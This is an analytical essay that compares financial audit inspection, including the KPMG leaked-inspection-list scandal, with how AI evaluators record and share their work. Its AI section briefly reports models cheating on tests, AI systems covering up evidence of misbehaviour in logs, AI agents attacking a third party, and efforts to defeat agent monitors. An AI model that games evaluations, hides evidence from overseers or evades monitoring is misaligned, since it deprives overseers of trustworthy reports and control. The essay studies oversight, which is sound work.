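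Most of the inspectors (80%) agreed that auditors respond to feedback because they want to keep criticism out of the inspection report, and 74% agreed that auditors want to avoid enforcement and fines. Yet most countries prohibit their regulators from publishing findings about individual audit firms. Inspectors also agreed, by a smaller majority (57%), that auditors ignore feedback when they believe the mistake was a one-off, and many thought auditors sometimes do nothing because they care more about keeping fees low than about improving audits.

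People who have left the PCAOB seem more critical of it. Loyola University Chicago's *U.S. Auditing Watchdog’s Inspections Program Needs Work* summarises a study of former inspectors whose experience spanned 2004 to 2021. They discussed deficiencies they had personally identified as real audit failures. The study concluded that the PCAOB trained its inspectors inadequately and "sanitized" its public reports. Former staff can speak more freely than current staff, although some may have left because they were unhappy.

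### British auditors on documenting their doubts

The FRC, the British audit regulator, found that auditors not challenging a company's managers enough was a key factor in more than 80% of the audits it judged to need more than minor improvements. In January 2022 it commissioned a research agency, BritainThinks, to find out what helps or stops auditors from challenging managers. The agency interviewed 21 partners and ran 21 focus groups with a total of 120 auditors below partner level, all from seven large firms.

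The FRC's *Audit Firm Culture Report* contains both sides of the argument over paperwork. Some firms had introduced a "scepticism template", a form on which auditors must justify their treatment of an estimate or assumption. Several junior auditors said that having to explain themselves in the working papers taught them to question things. Kim and Trotman found something similar for novices in an experiment.

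Many senior auditors and partners were less happy. They said that the FRC kept demanding more documentation and that they did not know what it wanted them to write. Under a tight deadline, they had to either complete every form to a lower standard or choose which ones to do well and risk choosing the wrong ones. One said that when the company sends documents late, teams start to think it is "too late to make a challenge". In these accounts, documentation takes time from judgement because the deadline is fixed, as in the effort model's rigid-budget case.

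Partners had strong personal reasons to care about their grades. One said that prospective clients may ask about a partner's past inspection results, and that a bad result can shorten a partner's career. Auditors also faced pressure from the companies they audited, and adjusted files for them as well as for the regulator. Some managers and junior auditors described partners who dismissed concerns without explanation, or documentation that someone had amended to keep the company happy.

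BritainThinks chose the junior auditors and managers at random from staff lists, so firms could not choose who took part, though people could still decline. It picked partners known for good audits, who may have had better experiences with inspectors than most. The FRC did not see the agency's notes, but focus group participants spoke in front of colleagues from their own firm, and some may have held back.

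### Where the two sides agree

Auditors have an interest in lighter inspection, and inspectors want to believe that their work matters, a problem Hanlon and Shroff acknowledge in their own survey. Both groups are therefore most convincing when they say things that go against their interests. Auditors who resented the PCAOB still told Westermann and colleagues that audits had improved. Inspectors reported that auditors sometimes "fix" closed files, which reflects badly on the inspection system.

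Auditors and inspectors also agree that inspection reached well beyond the files inspectors read, into training and quality control, and that it produced a great deal of documentation. They disagree about how much of that documentation was useful. Neither group is well placed to judge, because auditors notice the time each form takes but may not notice the errors it prevents, and inspectors reading a completed form don't see the work a team skipped to complete it.

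Some evidence suggests that the firms that objected most were not the best ones. *A Multi-Method Analysis of the PCAOB's Relationship With the Audit Profession* examined the letters that large audit firms wrote in reply to their early inspection reports, and drew on interviews with eight PCAOB inspectors and six audit partners about the resentment of those years. Firms whose letters were more negative in tone were more likely to have later findings that led a client to restate its accounts, and more likely to have quality control criticisms made public. Inspectors' hostility alone would not explain this pattern, because a restatement requires an actual error in the accounts, though inspectors may have searched harder at firms that had insulted them.

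Interviews with a few dozen volunteers show that people inside the firms recognise the behaviour that researchers inferred from audit hours, but they can't show what share of auditors tick boxes or think less critically. Interviews are less useful for learning about outright cheating, where the best evidence comes from enforcement cases.

### KPMG's advance knowledge of American inspections

The SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted, is the most detailed account of a firm cheating on its inspections. In September 2014 the PCAOB reported deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected for 2013. The deficiency rate had risen to 46% from 34% the year before, and KPMG's leaders made reducing it a priority.

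KPMG then hired Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect its audits at the PCAOB. He took confidential documents with him, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection in 2015, the focus areas and the criteria for choosing audits. He testified that David Middendorf, a senior partner, told him in his first week to remember who paid him. Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspections leader, sent Sweet a confidential document while he was pressing KPMG to hire her. She joined the firm that August. In 2016 and 2017 her friend Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB, passed her more inspection lists.

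| Year | What KPMG staff obtained | State of the audits | How they used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | The planned inspections, focus areas and selection criteria | Finished, with all but two files locked | Prepared partners for inspectors' questions |
| 2016 | The names of 13 clients | Opinions issued, but files still open | Reviewed and revised working papers |
| 2017 | A preliminary list, then a final list of 47 clients, with focus areas for the banks | Still under way | Warned some partners and added staff to two audits, until colleagues became suspicious |

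The 2016 list arrived during the 45 days that auditors then had to put a finished file in order. Senior staff reviewed the audit teams' papers for seven banks on the list and suggested changes. To hide the reason for the review, a partner told colleagues that it was routine and covered all 35 banks in an existing monitoring programme, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of David Britt, CPA* (2021).

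Inspectors had often criticised KPMG's work on banks' general allowances for bad loans, but in 2016 they made no comments on it. They called two of the audits whose files Sweet had reviewed "positive quality events", meaning examples good enough for the PCAOB to study. One of the partners involved worried that without another leaked list, the deficiencies would return and KPMG would struggle to explain why.

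After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected ten other KPMG bank audits as replacements and found deficiencies in the work on loan allowances in six. If inspectors had originally read all seven reworked files, they found such deficiencies in none of them. A gap that large in favour of the reworked files would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the rework, because the seven banks had already received extra attention under the monitoring programme, and inspectors may have judged the replacements more harshly after learning of the misconduct.

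KPMG paid a $50 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Going Concern reported that the PCAOB later fined Scott Marcello, the firm's former vice chair of audit, $100,000.

The criminal cases failed on a point of law. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in March 2019, and a judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, according to *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. Wire fraud requires the theft of money or property. After an appeals court ruled in another case that advance information about a regulator's plans was not government property, prosecutors conceded that they had not proved the PCAOB's information was property either, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands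 Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023).

The government then dropped the charges against both men. Courts also threw out the convictions of the four people who had pleaded guilty, as Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports. Holder had already served eight months in prison. None of this changed the facts that KPMG had admitted to the SEC.

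### What a list of selected audits is worth

As in the effort model, a firm with the list needs to prepare only the audits that inspectors will read. If inspectors read 50 of its 1,000 audits, the firm avoids about 95% of the work of preparing every file.

In April 2015 KPMG also hired an outside consultant to predict which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect, and Sweet later gave the consultant confidential information about how the PCAOB chose them. Academics have since built models that make similar predictions using only public data. If a regulator chooses audits predictably, firms can work out much of its inspection list even when the list is kept secret.

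Locking files sooner prevents only some of this. KPMG cut its own limit to two business days after the auditor's report, and the PCAOB has since shortened the general deadline. An earlier lock would have made the 2016 rework much harder. But the 2017 list arrived while the audits were still in progress, when teams could legitimately do more testing and record it. Those audits might have improved, but inspectors would have read good files and learned little from them about the firm's other audits. Aobdia and Petacchi found the same problem when partners could predict their firm's internal reviews.

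The leaked lists also helped KPMG's partners prepare for interviews with inspectors. Internal training materials stressed the "best first answer" to an inspector's question, and KPMG's national office believed that good answers significantly affected whether inspectors found a deficiency. A partner who knew why the PCAOB had chosen an audit could rehearse answers to the questions inspectors were likely to ask. Interviews are meant to let inspectors look beyond the paperwork, but a prepared team can influence what inspectors learn from them as well.

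### Altered records in Britain and Brazil

In July 2022 a disciplinary tribunal fined KPMG's British firm £14.4 million because its staff had given false or misleading information and documents to inspectors from its regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). The inspections concerned the audits of Carillion, a construction and outsourcing company that collapsed in January 2018, and Regenersis, a technology company. In the Carillion inspection, staff created minutes of meetings after the event and let inspectors believe the minutes were part of the original record. KPMG discovered the misconduct itself and reported it to the FRC. The tribunal reduced the fine from £20 million because the firm had cooperated and admitted what happened.

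At Deloitte's Brazilian firm, altered working papers concealed an audit that senior staff knew was bad. The firm had issued a false audit report on the airline Gol, and its staff altered the papers before PCAOB inspectors arrived in 2012. When the PCAOB opened an enforcement investigation, some of those involved tried to obstruct it and gave false testimony. In December 2016 the PCAOB fined the firm $8 million, its largest penalty at the time. It also punished 12 of the firm's former partners and staff.

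The Brazilian case is more serious than the two KPMG cases because the file hid a false opinion. In the KPMG cases, the firms were penalised for how they behaved towards the inspectors, and the conclusions of the audits whose records were tampered with may have been right. A junior auditor who invents minutes of a meeting that did take place deceives the inspector even if the accounts are correct.

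### How the misconduct came to light

One partner's suspicion exposed the American KPMG scheme. In February 2017 Sweet warned her that inspectors would be looking at her audit, which made her suspect that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB. The inspectors who had read the reworked 2016 files had not noticed anything wrong, and had praised two of them.

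Inspectors had little chance of noticing the changes. The company's own auditor assembles the audit file as evidence, and a competent forger knows what inspectors expect to find there. Even a log of every edit might not have exposed KPMG in 2016, because teams normally worked on their files during those 45 days. Proving that staff had misused the time required emails and testimony about why they had made the changes. Enforcement staff can demand such material, but inspectors reading selected focus areas would not normally see it.

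A regulator can compare an audit file with records that the audit team doesn't control, such as server backups, time sheets or the client's copy of a meeting invitation. If the file contains minutes that the client can't find in its own records, that would be a reason to look further. The comparison works less well for a note of the auditor's private reasoning, since no second copy should exist.

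Regulators therefore depend heavily on people inside the firms. They encourage firms to come forward by punishing them less if they report themselves, and both the SEC and the British tribunal took self-reporting into account. The FRC (2026) has since added new ways to resolve cases, partly to encourage firms to engage earlier. But too large a discount can weaken deterrence, because a firm that expects a small fine has less to fear from cheating.

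Another part of the KPMG order shows the limits of relying on insiders. Auditors at every level shared answers to internal training exams. Until November 2015, some could also lower the pass mark by changing a number in the exam's web link, and a few passed with less than 25% of their answers correct. Before KPMG began investigating, nobody had used its ethics hotline to report the sharing of answers.

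The KPMG case is awkward for regulators that want to rely more on firms' quality control systems, because the people who used the leaked inspection lists worked in the national office that ran KPMG's system. The firm's exam results would also have suggested that its staff were well trained. A regulator that repeated some of the firm's tests might have caught the lowered pass marks, because the exam software was checking scores against the wrong number. It would have had more trouble detecting correct answers copied from a colleague.

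### Staff who move between firms and regulators

KPMG recruited Sweet and Holder from the regulator that inspected it. Economists call this movement a revolving door, and worry that inspectors will go easy on firms that might later employ them. But in Hanlon and Shroff's survey, few inspectors seemed to have joined a regulator to get a better-paid job at a firm later. Most said they joined for work-life balance and an interest in auditing. Those who did want such a job have an obvious motive not to say so, and a firm needs only one or two willing people to obtain a list.

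Movement from audit firms to the regulator also raises doubts, such as those on the CLS Blue Sky Blog about former EY staff who now lead the PCAOB. But regulators need people who know how audits work. Critics of public inspection have long complained that inspectors lack the expertise of practising auditors, and the former PCAOB inspectors thought their training had been inadequate. A ban on hiring from firms would make both problems worse.

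A waiting period before inspectors could join a firm they had inspected would have delayed Sweet's move until most of what he took was out of date. It would not have stopped Wada, who was still at the PCAOB when he leaked the lists. According to the SEC, he was angry that he had just been passed over for promotion. Limiting how many people can see the full list, and recording who opens it, would address leaks by current staff more directly.

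### How common tampering might be

Enforcement cases can't show how often auditors tamper with files. As with restatements, the number of known cases depends partly on how often someone discovers them. It also depends on how willing the regulator is to pursue them. According to Cornerstone Research, the PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions of all kinds in 2025, 27% fewer than in 2024, but that drop isn't evidence that auditors behaved better.

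Hanlon and Shroff asked inspectors for their impressions instead. Only 8% said auditors never "fix" closed files before an inspection, and 48% said they rarely do. The other 44% chose neither answer, and most of them presumably thought it happened more often. Inspectors were less suspicious about leaks. A third said auditors never improperly obtain confidential information about upcoming inspections, and 48% said they rarely do.

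The inspectors' answers are opinions about conduct that people try to hide, and an inspector who has seen one doctored file may suspect many others. Inspectors may also disagree about what counts as fixing a file, since the rules allow some additions after it is closed. But their answers about leaks match some outside evidence. Inspections had a weaker effect on abnormal accruals in countries where inspectors thought firms more often obtained confidential information. With so few countries, other differences could explain this, but it is what one would expect if firms that know which audits will be inspected improve only those audits.

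## What records AI evaluators keep and who may read them

Inspectors can retrace an auditor's work because auditors must follow a standard on what to put in the file and how long to keep it. There is no such standard for AI evaluators, who test frontier models (the most capable AI systems) for dangerous abilities and behaviour. As of late 2026, each evaluator still largely decides for itself what to record, and who else may read the record depends mostly on private agreements with the company that built the model.

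### Who tests frontier models

Developers test their own models and describe the results in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model. Government institutes and private organisations also test some models before release. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes as outside testers of its o3 model, along with the private organisations METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe by acting on their own. Apollo Research looks for "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions.

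OpenAI describes this outside work as open-ended testing in which each team uses its own methods. The outside teams therefore initially hold much of the evaluation record, and the system card contains only a summary of it.

Some evaluators also review developers' own work. METR's *Updates* for 2026 list pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of Anthropic's reports on its own risks, and two three-week attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents. Reviewing a risk report is closer to an audit inspector's work than testing a model is, because METR reads a record that someone else made instead of creating its own.

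### What a published conclusion looks like

A clean audit opinion has standard wording, but AI evaluators write their conclusions in whatever form suits the question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

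An earlier review judged the evidence separately from the conclusion, as the PCAOB does. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". This resembles a Part I.A deficiency in an audit of accounts that turned out to be correct.

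Other conclusions are estimates. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark behind this estimate gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR published that range, but if an evaluator reported only its preferred figure, readers could not tell how much it depended on the choice of analysis.

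Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature. She points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can compare accounts with accounting rules, but an AI evaluator often has to argue for its method as well as its result, so its reasoning is an especially important part of the record.

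### What an evaluation leaves behind

An evaluation produces far more material than its report contains. Practice varies, but recent system cards and evaluators' reports suggest roughly the following pattern.

| Record | What a reviewer could learn from it | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan | What result the team had decided in advance would count as dangerous | The public, in outline |
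| Model version | Whether the team tested the model that the company released | The public sees the name, and the developer and evaluator know the exact version |
| Tools and prompts | Whether the model had a fair chance to succeed | The public, in part |
| Attempts to draw out full ability | How hard the team tried before deciding that the model couldn't do something | Mostly the team, though reports often describe the successful method |
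| Transcripts | What the model did, step by step | The team and sometimes the developer, with a few extracts for the public |
| Scoring | Whether the graders applied their criteria consistently | The public sees the method but seldom the marked answers |
| Discarded runs | Whether the team dropped results for good reasons | Often only the team, if it keeps them |
| Reasoning from scores to conclusion | Whether the evidence supports the claim | The public sees the final argument, while drafts and internal objections stay private |

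The exact model version matters because developers keep training a model while others test it. OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates for release. A reassuring result from an early version may be weak evidence about the model customers later use.

Elicitation is the attempt to draw out a model's full ability. A half-hearted attempt can make a dangerous model look safe. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time with o3 than with an earlier model and expected more elicitation to produce higher scores. If a model succeeds at a task on 10% of attempts, a team that tries once will probably see it fail, but a team that tries ten times has a 65% chance of seeing at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts to interpret a report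 that the model "could not do" the task.

Discarded runs can change a score just as much. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used an AI system to review the model's reasoning and found many cases of cheating, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 tests but cheats in 15 of those 30. Its score is 30% if the evaluator accepts every pass, 15% if it counts cheating as failure and 18% if it discards the runs with cheating. Each choice is defensible, but a reviewer needs the discarded transcripts to check which runs involved cheating.

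METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. Auditors similarly collect written assurances from a company's managers, but they can't base an opinion on those alone.

Developers publish some of their methods in detail. The Future of Life Institute (2025) looked for trials that measured how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks and found one among seven developers' disclosures. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Readers can judge this design but can't regrade the plans, which Anthropic could hardly publish. Some evaluation records will always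 be too dangerous to make public.

People altered the audit papers at KPMG and at Deloitte's Brazilian firm, but in an AI evaluation the model under test may also be able to interfere with the logs. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and argued that companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as any other critical security system.

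### Proposals for fuller reporting

Researchers have proposed standard lists of what an evaluation report should contain. In 2025, Staufer and colleagues suggested that evaluations come with "audit cards" stating who carried out the evaluation, what access they had, how they worked and whether anyone reviewed the result. The same year, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. Developers following it would explain what threat a test represents, how they elicited the model's abilities and scored its answers, how people performed on the same test, and how they interpreted the results.

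AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the conditions under which an evaluator works. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, plans to use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

Standard reports would also make results easier to compare. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said inconsistent methods make comparison difficult. She noted that the software around a model, called a harness, can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, and that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Most developers of leading models keep their weights secret. Even a perfect report would still be the evaluator's own summary, so reading it would be like reading an auditor's memo without seeing the invoices.

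### Anthropic's terms for METR

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given a team from METR access like an employee's. The company says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants outsiders to read that material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with similar access to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

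These terms are better for METR than the previous ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the previous terms, which allowed Anthropic to redact any part of the review or block it entirely, though it did neither. The reviewers made some small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all their conclusions.

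Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

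METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of METR's report know which company it concerns, but have to trust METR's reading of evidence they can't see, much of which METR thought had several plausible interpretations. The PCAOB's reports, by contrast, describe what an auditor did wrong but leave out the client's name.

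METR has sometimes helped readers by assessing a company's redactions. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) read Anthropic's original report in full and assessed, among other things, whether it agreed with the company's stated reasons for each type of redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material it drew on from that review: five redacted passages, a draft of an internal Anthropic review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. Outsiders can't check METR's judgement without this material, but they can see from the list what METR used.

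### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the agreements' terms.

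| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
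| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's pilot is the closest of the four to an audit inspection, because Transluce's staff will review evaluations that OpenAI has already run. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they may read selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it, whereas a PCAOB inspector doesn't need the audit firm's permission to open another file.

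OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. In return, Transluce may publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The complete report goes to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, which can also hear Transluce's complaints. Transluce accepts no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

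Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. PCAOB inspectors also refuse to rely on conversation alone, but they do so to stop firms from explaining away findings, whereas Apollo's rule could keep a finding out of its report.

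Critics consider this much less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with that employee. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

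The internal messages matter because nobody wrote them for an assessor. KPMG's audit files looked excellent, but emails and testimony helped investigators prove how the firm had used leaked inspection lists.

OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include early access to findings, with time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible when a report describes a way to defeat a safeguard, but a long delay would leave the public relying on an out-of-date account.

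### What laws and codes require

The main laws and codes put duties on developers, and outside evaluators come into them mostly as people whom developers may hire.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed rules on records. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a report that includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Signatories must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations and the results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, compared with seven years for an American audit file.

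The regulator sees some of the raw record in random samples, but five transcripts is a small sample. If graders had wrongly scored one transcript in ten, a random five would include none of the wrongly scored ones 59% of the time. The developer also draws the sample, whereas audit inspectors choose their own.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer may redact trade secrets and information that would threaten security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law gives the public no right to see the transcripts behind the summaries.

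New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The version of its RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterward. The replication requirement resembles the PCAOB's test for an audit file. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it along the lines of California's law, which has no replication rule.

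Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic has also set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support evaluators inside AI companies, including their funding, access and independence.

### Who reviews the evaluators

Under the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements, outsiders review the developers. Transluce will examine the work of OpenAI's in-house evaluators, but no regulator routinely inspects the files of METR, Apollo Research or Transluce to check whether their evidence supported their conclusions.

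Evaluators do some checking of their own work. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR (2026) scanned its past evaluations for signs that AI agents had hacked third parties and reported finding no evidence so far. It also disclosed two security incidents, including the theft of a key that gave access to public AI models. METR deserves credit for these disclosures, but it was reporting on its own conduct.

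METR's confidentiality rules limit who could check its work, even inside METR. Only the researchers directly involved may know about a model its developer has not made public, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). Developers would be unlikely to share their secrets without such rules. But auditors write their files for an experienced colleague with no connection to the audit, and at METR such a colleague may not be allowed to see the record of an evaluation.

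Developers provide some outside scrutiny of evaluators. They comment on drafts, and Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that Anthropic now sets security requirements for the outside organisations that test its models. But a developer has much less reason to point out an error that makes its model look safe than one that makes it look dangerous.

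Some critics doubt that evaluators are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR's staff might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the standards that apply to accountants. METR relies on donations, and its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest.

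These ties do not seem to have made METR docile, since it criticized Anthropic's February report. But an independent evaluator can still do poor work. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and no regulator is responsible for checking METR's own files for similar mistakes.

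## What an inspection of AI evaluators' records would require

To inspect METR's files the way the PCAOB inspects Deloitte's, a regulator would need a standard to judge them by, a complete record, a legal right to read it and some way to penalise bad work. Laws for AI evaluators provide a few of these, mostly in California and mostly starting in 2028 or 2029.

California's governor signed two such laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from 2029 to register with the state first. Registered auditors must tell the client what they could not assess, keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years and refuse to audit their own work. The second, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification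 organizations", which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing risk.

A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon would probably fall outside that definition, so these rules may not apply to much of what METR and Apollo Research do.

| Part of an inspection | Company auditors | AI evaluators at the end of 2026 | Does it exist for AI? |
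|---|---|---|---|
| Standard to judge against | PCAOB or FRC auditing standards | Voluntary reporting lists; Californian criteria due by 2028 | Partly |
| Complete, closed record | American files close in 14 days and last seven years | Ten-year retention in California from 2029, with no closing date | Partly |
| Legal access | Inspectors can open any file they choose | California may demand information after a complaint, from 2029 | Partly |
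| Qualified, independent inspectors | Staff of a public regulator | Nobody has this job | No |
| Unpredictable selection | Some audits chosen at random | No selection takes place | No |
| Graded findings | Parts I.A and I.B, or the FRC's four grades | No scale | No |
| Right of reply | 30 days to dispute a draft report | A Californian auditor may contest removal from the register | Partly |
| Deadline to cure faults | 12 months for quality control criticisms | A "reasonable opportunity" before removal | Partly |
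| Publication | A public report on each American firm | A public register, but no findings about auditors' work | No |
| Sanctions | Fines and bans | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General | Partly |

California may investigate an auditor when someone reports a violation, but it doesn't have to inspect auditors' files routinely. Complaints can expose misconduct that an insider recognises, as one partner's suspicion did at KPMG, and AB 1405 protects employees who report their own firm. Complaints are much less likely to expose honest but careless work, because outsiders can't see the auditor's files and developers rarely complain about reassuring results.

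### A standard that can survive new methods

Financial auditing relies on accounting standards, which define what the accounts should show, and auditing standards, which define how thoroughly someone should check them. NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, part of an American government report on AI accountability, describes how a private board sets accounting standards under the SEC's oversight, while the PCAOB deals with auditing standards. AI evaluators have no equivalent of either. They have no agreed threshold at which a model's help with a dangerous task becomes "significant", and no agreed minimum number of people or attempts for a test.

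Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Writing one will be hard because, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", but few may be available yet.

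An inspector could avoid this problem by judging each evaluator against its own test plan. Homewood and co-authors propose something similar for developers in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). Their reviewers would check whether a company follows its own safety framework, and a separate review would judge whether the framework is good enough. Such a check is useful, but an evaluator with an undemanding plan could pass it easily, for example by promising to test a model for one afternoon and then doing so.

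A better starting point is the PCAOB's documentation test, which requires that an experienced outsider be able to follow the work from the file. Evaluators could adopt that rule now. It would stay the same when testing methods change and would not force a skilled team to use an outdated test. It would also be consistent with Gao and Zhang's model, in which strict minimum standards do the most harm where the work is complex.

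The file also needs a closing date. It makes sense to lock the file when the evaluator delivers its conclusion, because that conclusion matters most when the developer decides whether to release the model. The evaluator should date and explain any later additions. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act, a federal proposal, a step forward but argues that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time.

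A developer's secrecy can make an auditor's work hard to inspect, as a new Illinois law illustrates. From 2028, the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). An engrossed version of the bill, from before final passage, gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary but lets the developer restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). An auditor working under those restrictions could read all the evidence but leave with too little of it to show an inspector later. To avoid this, the developer could store a sealed copy of the evidence that neither the developer nor the auditor can change, and the inspector could open it on the developer's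 premises.

### An invented example: "no significant help"

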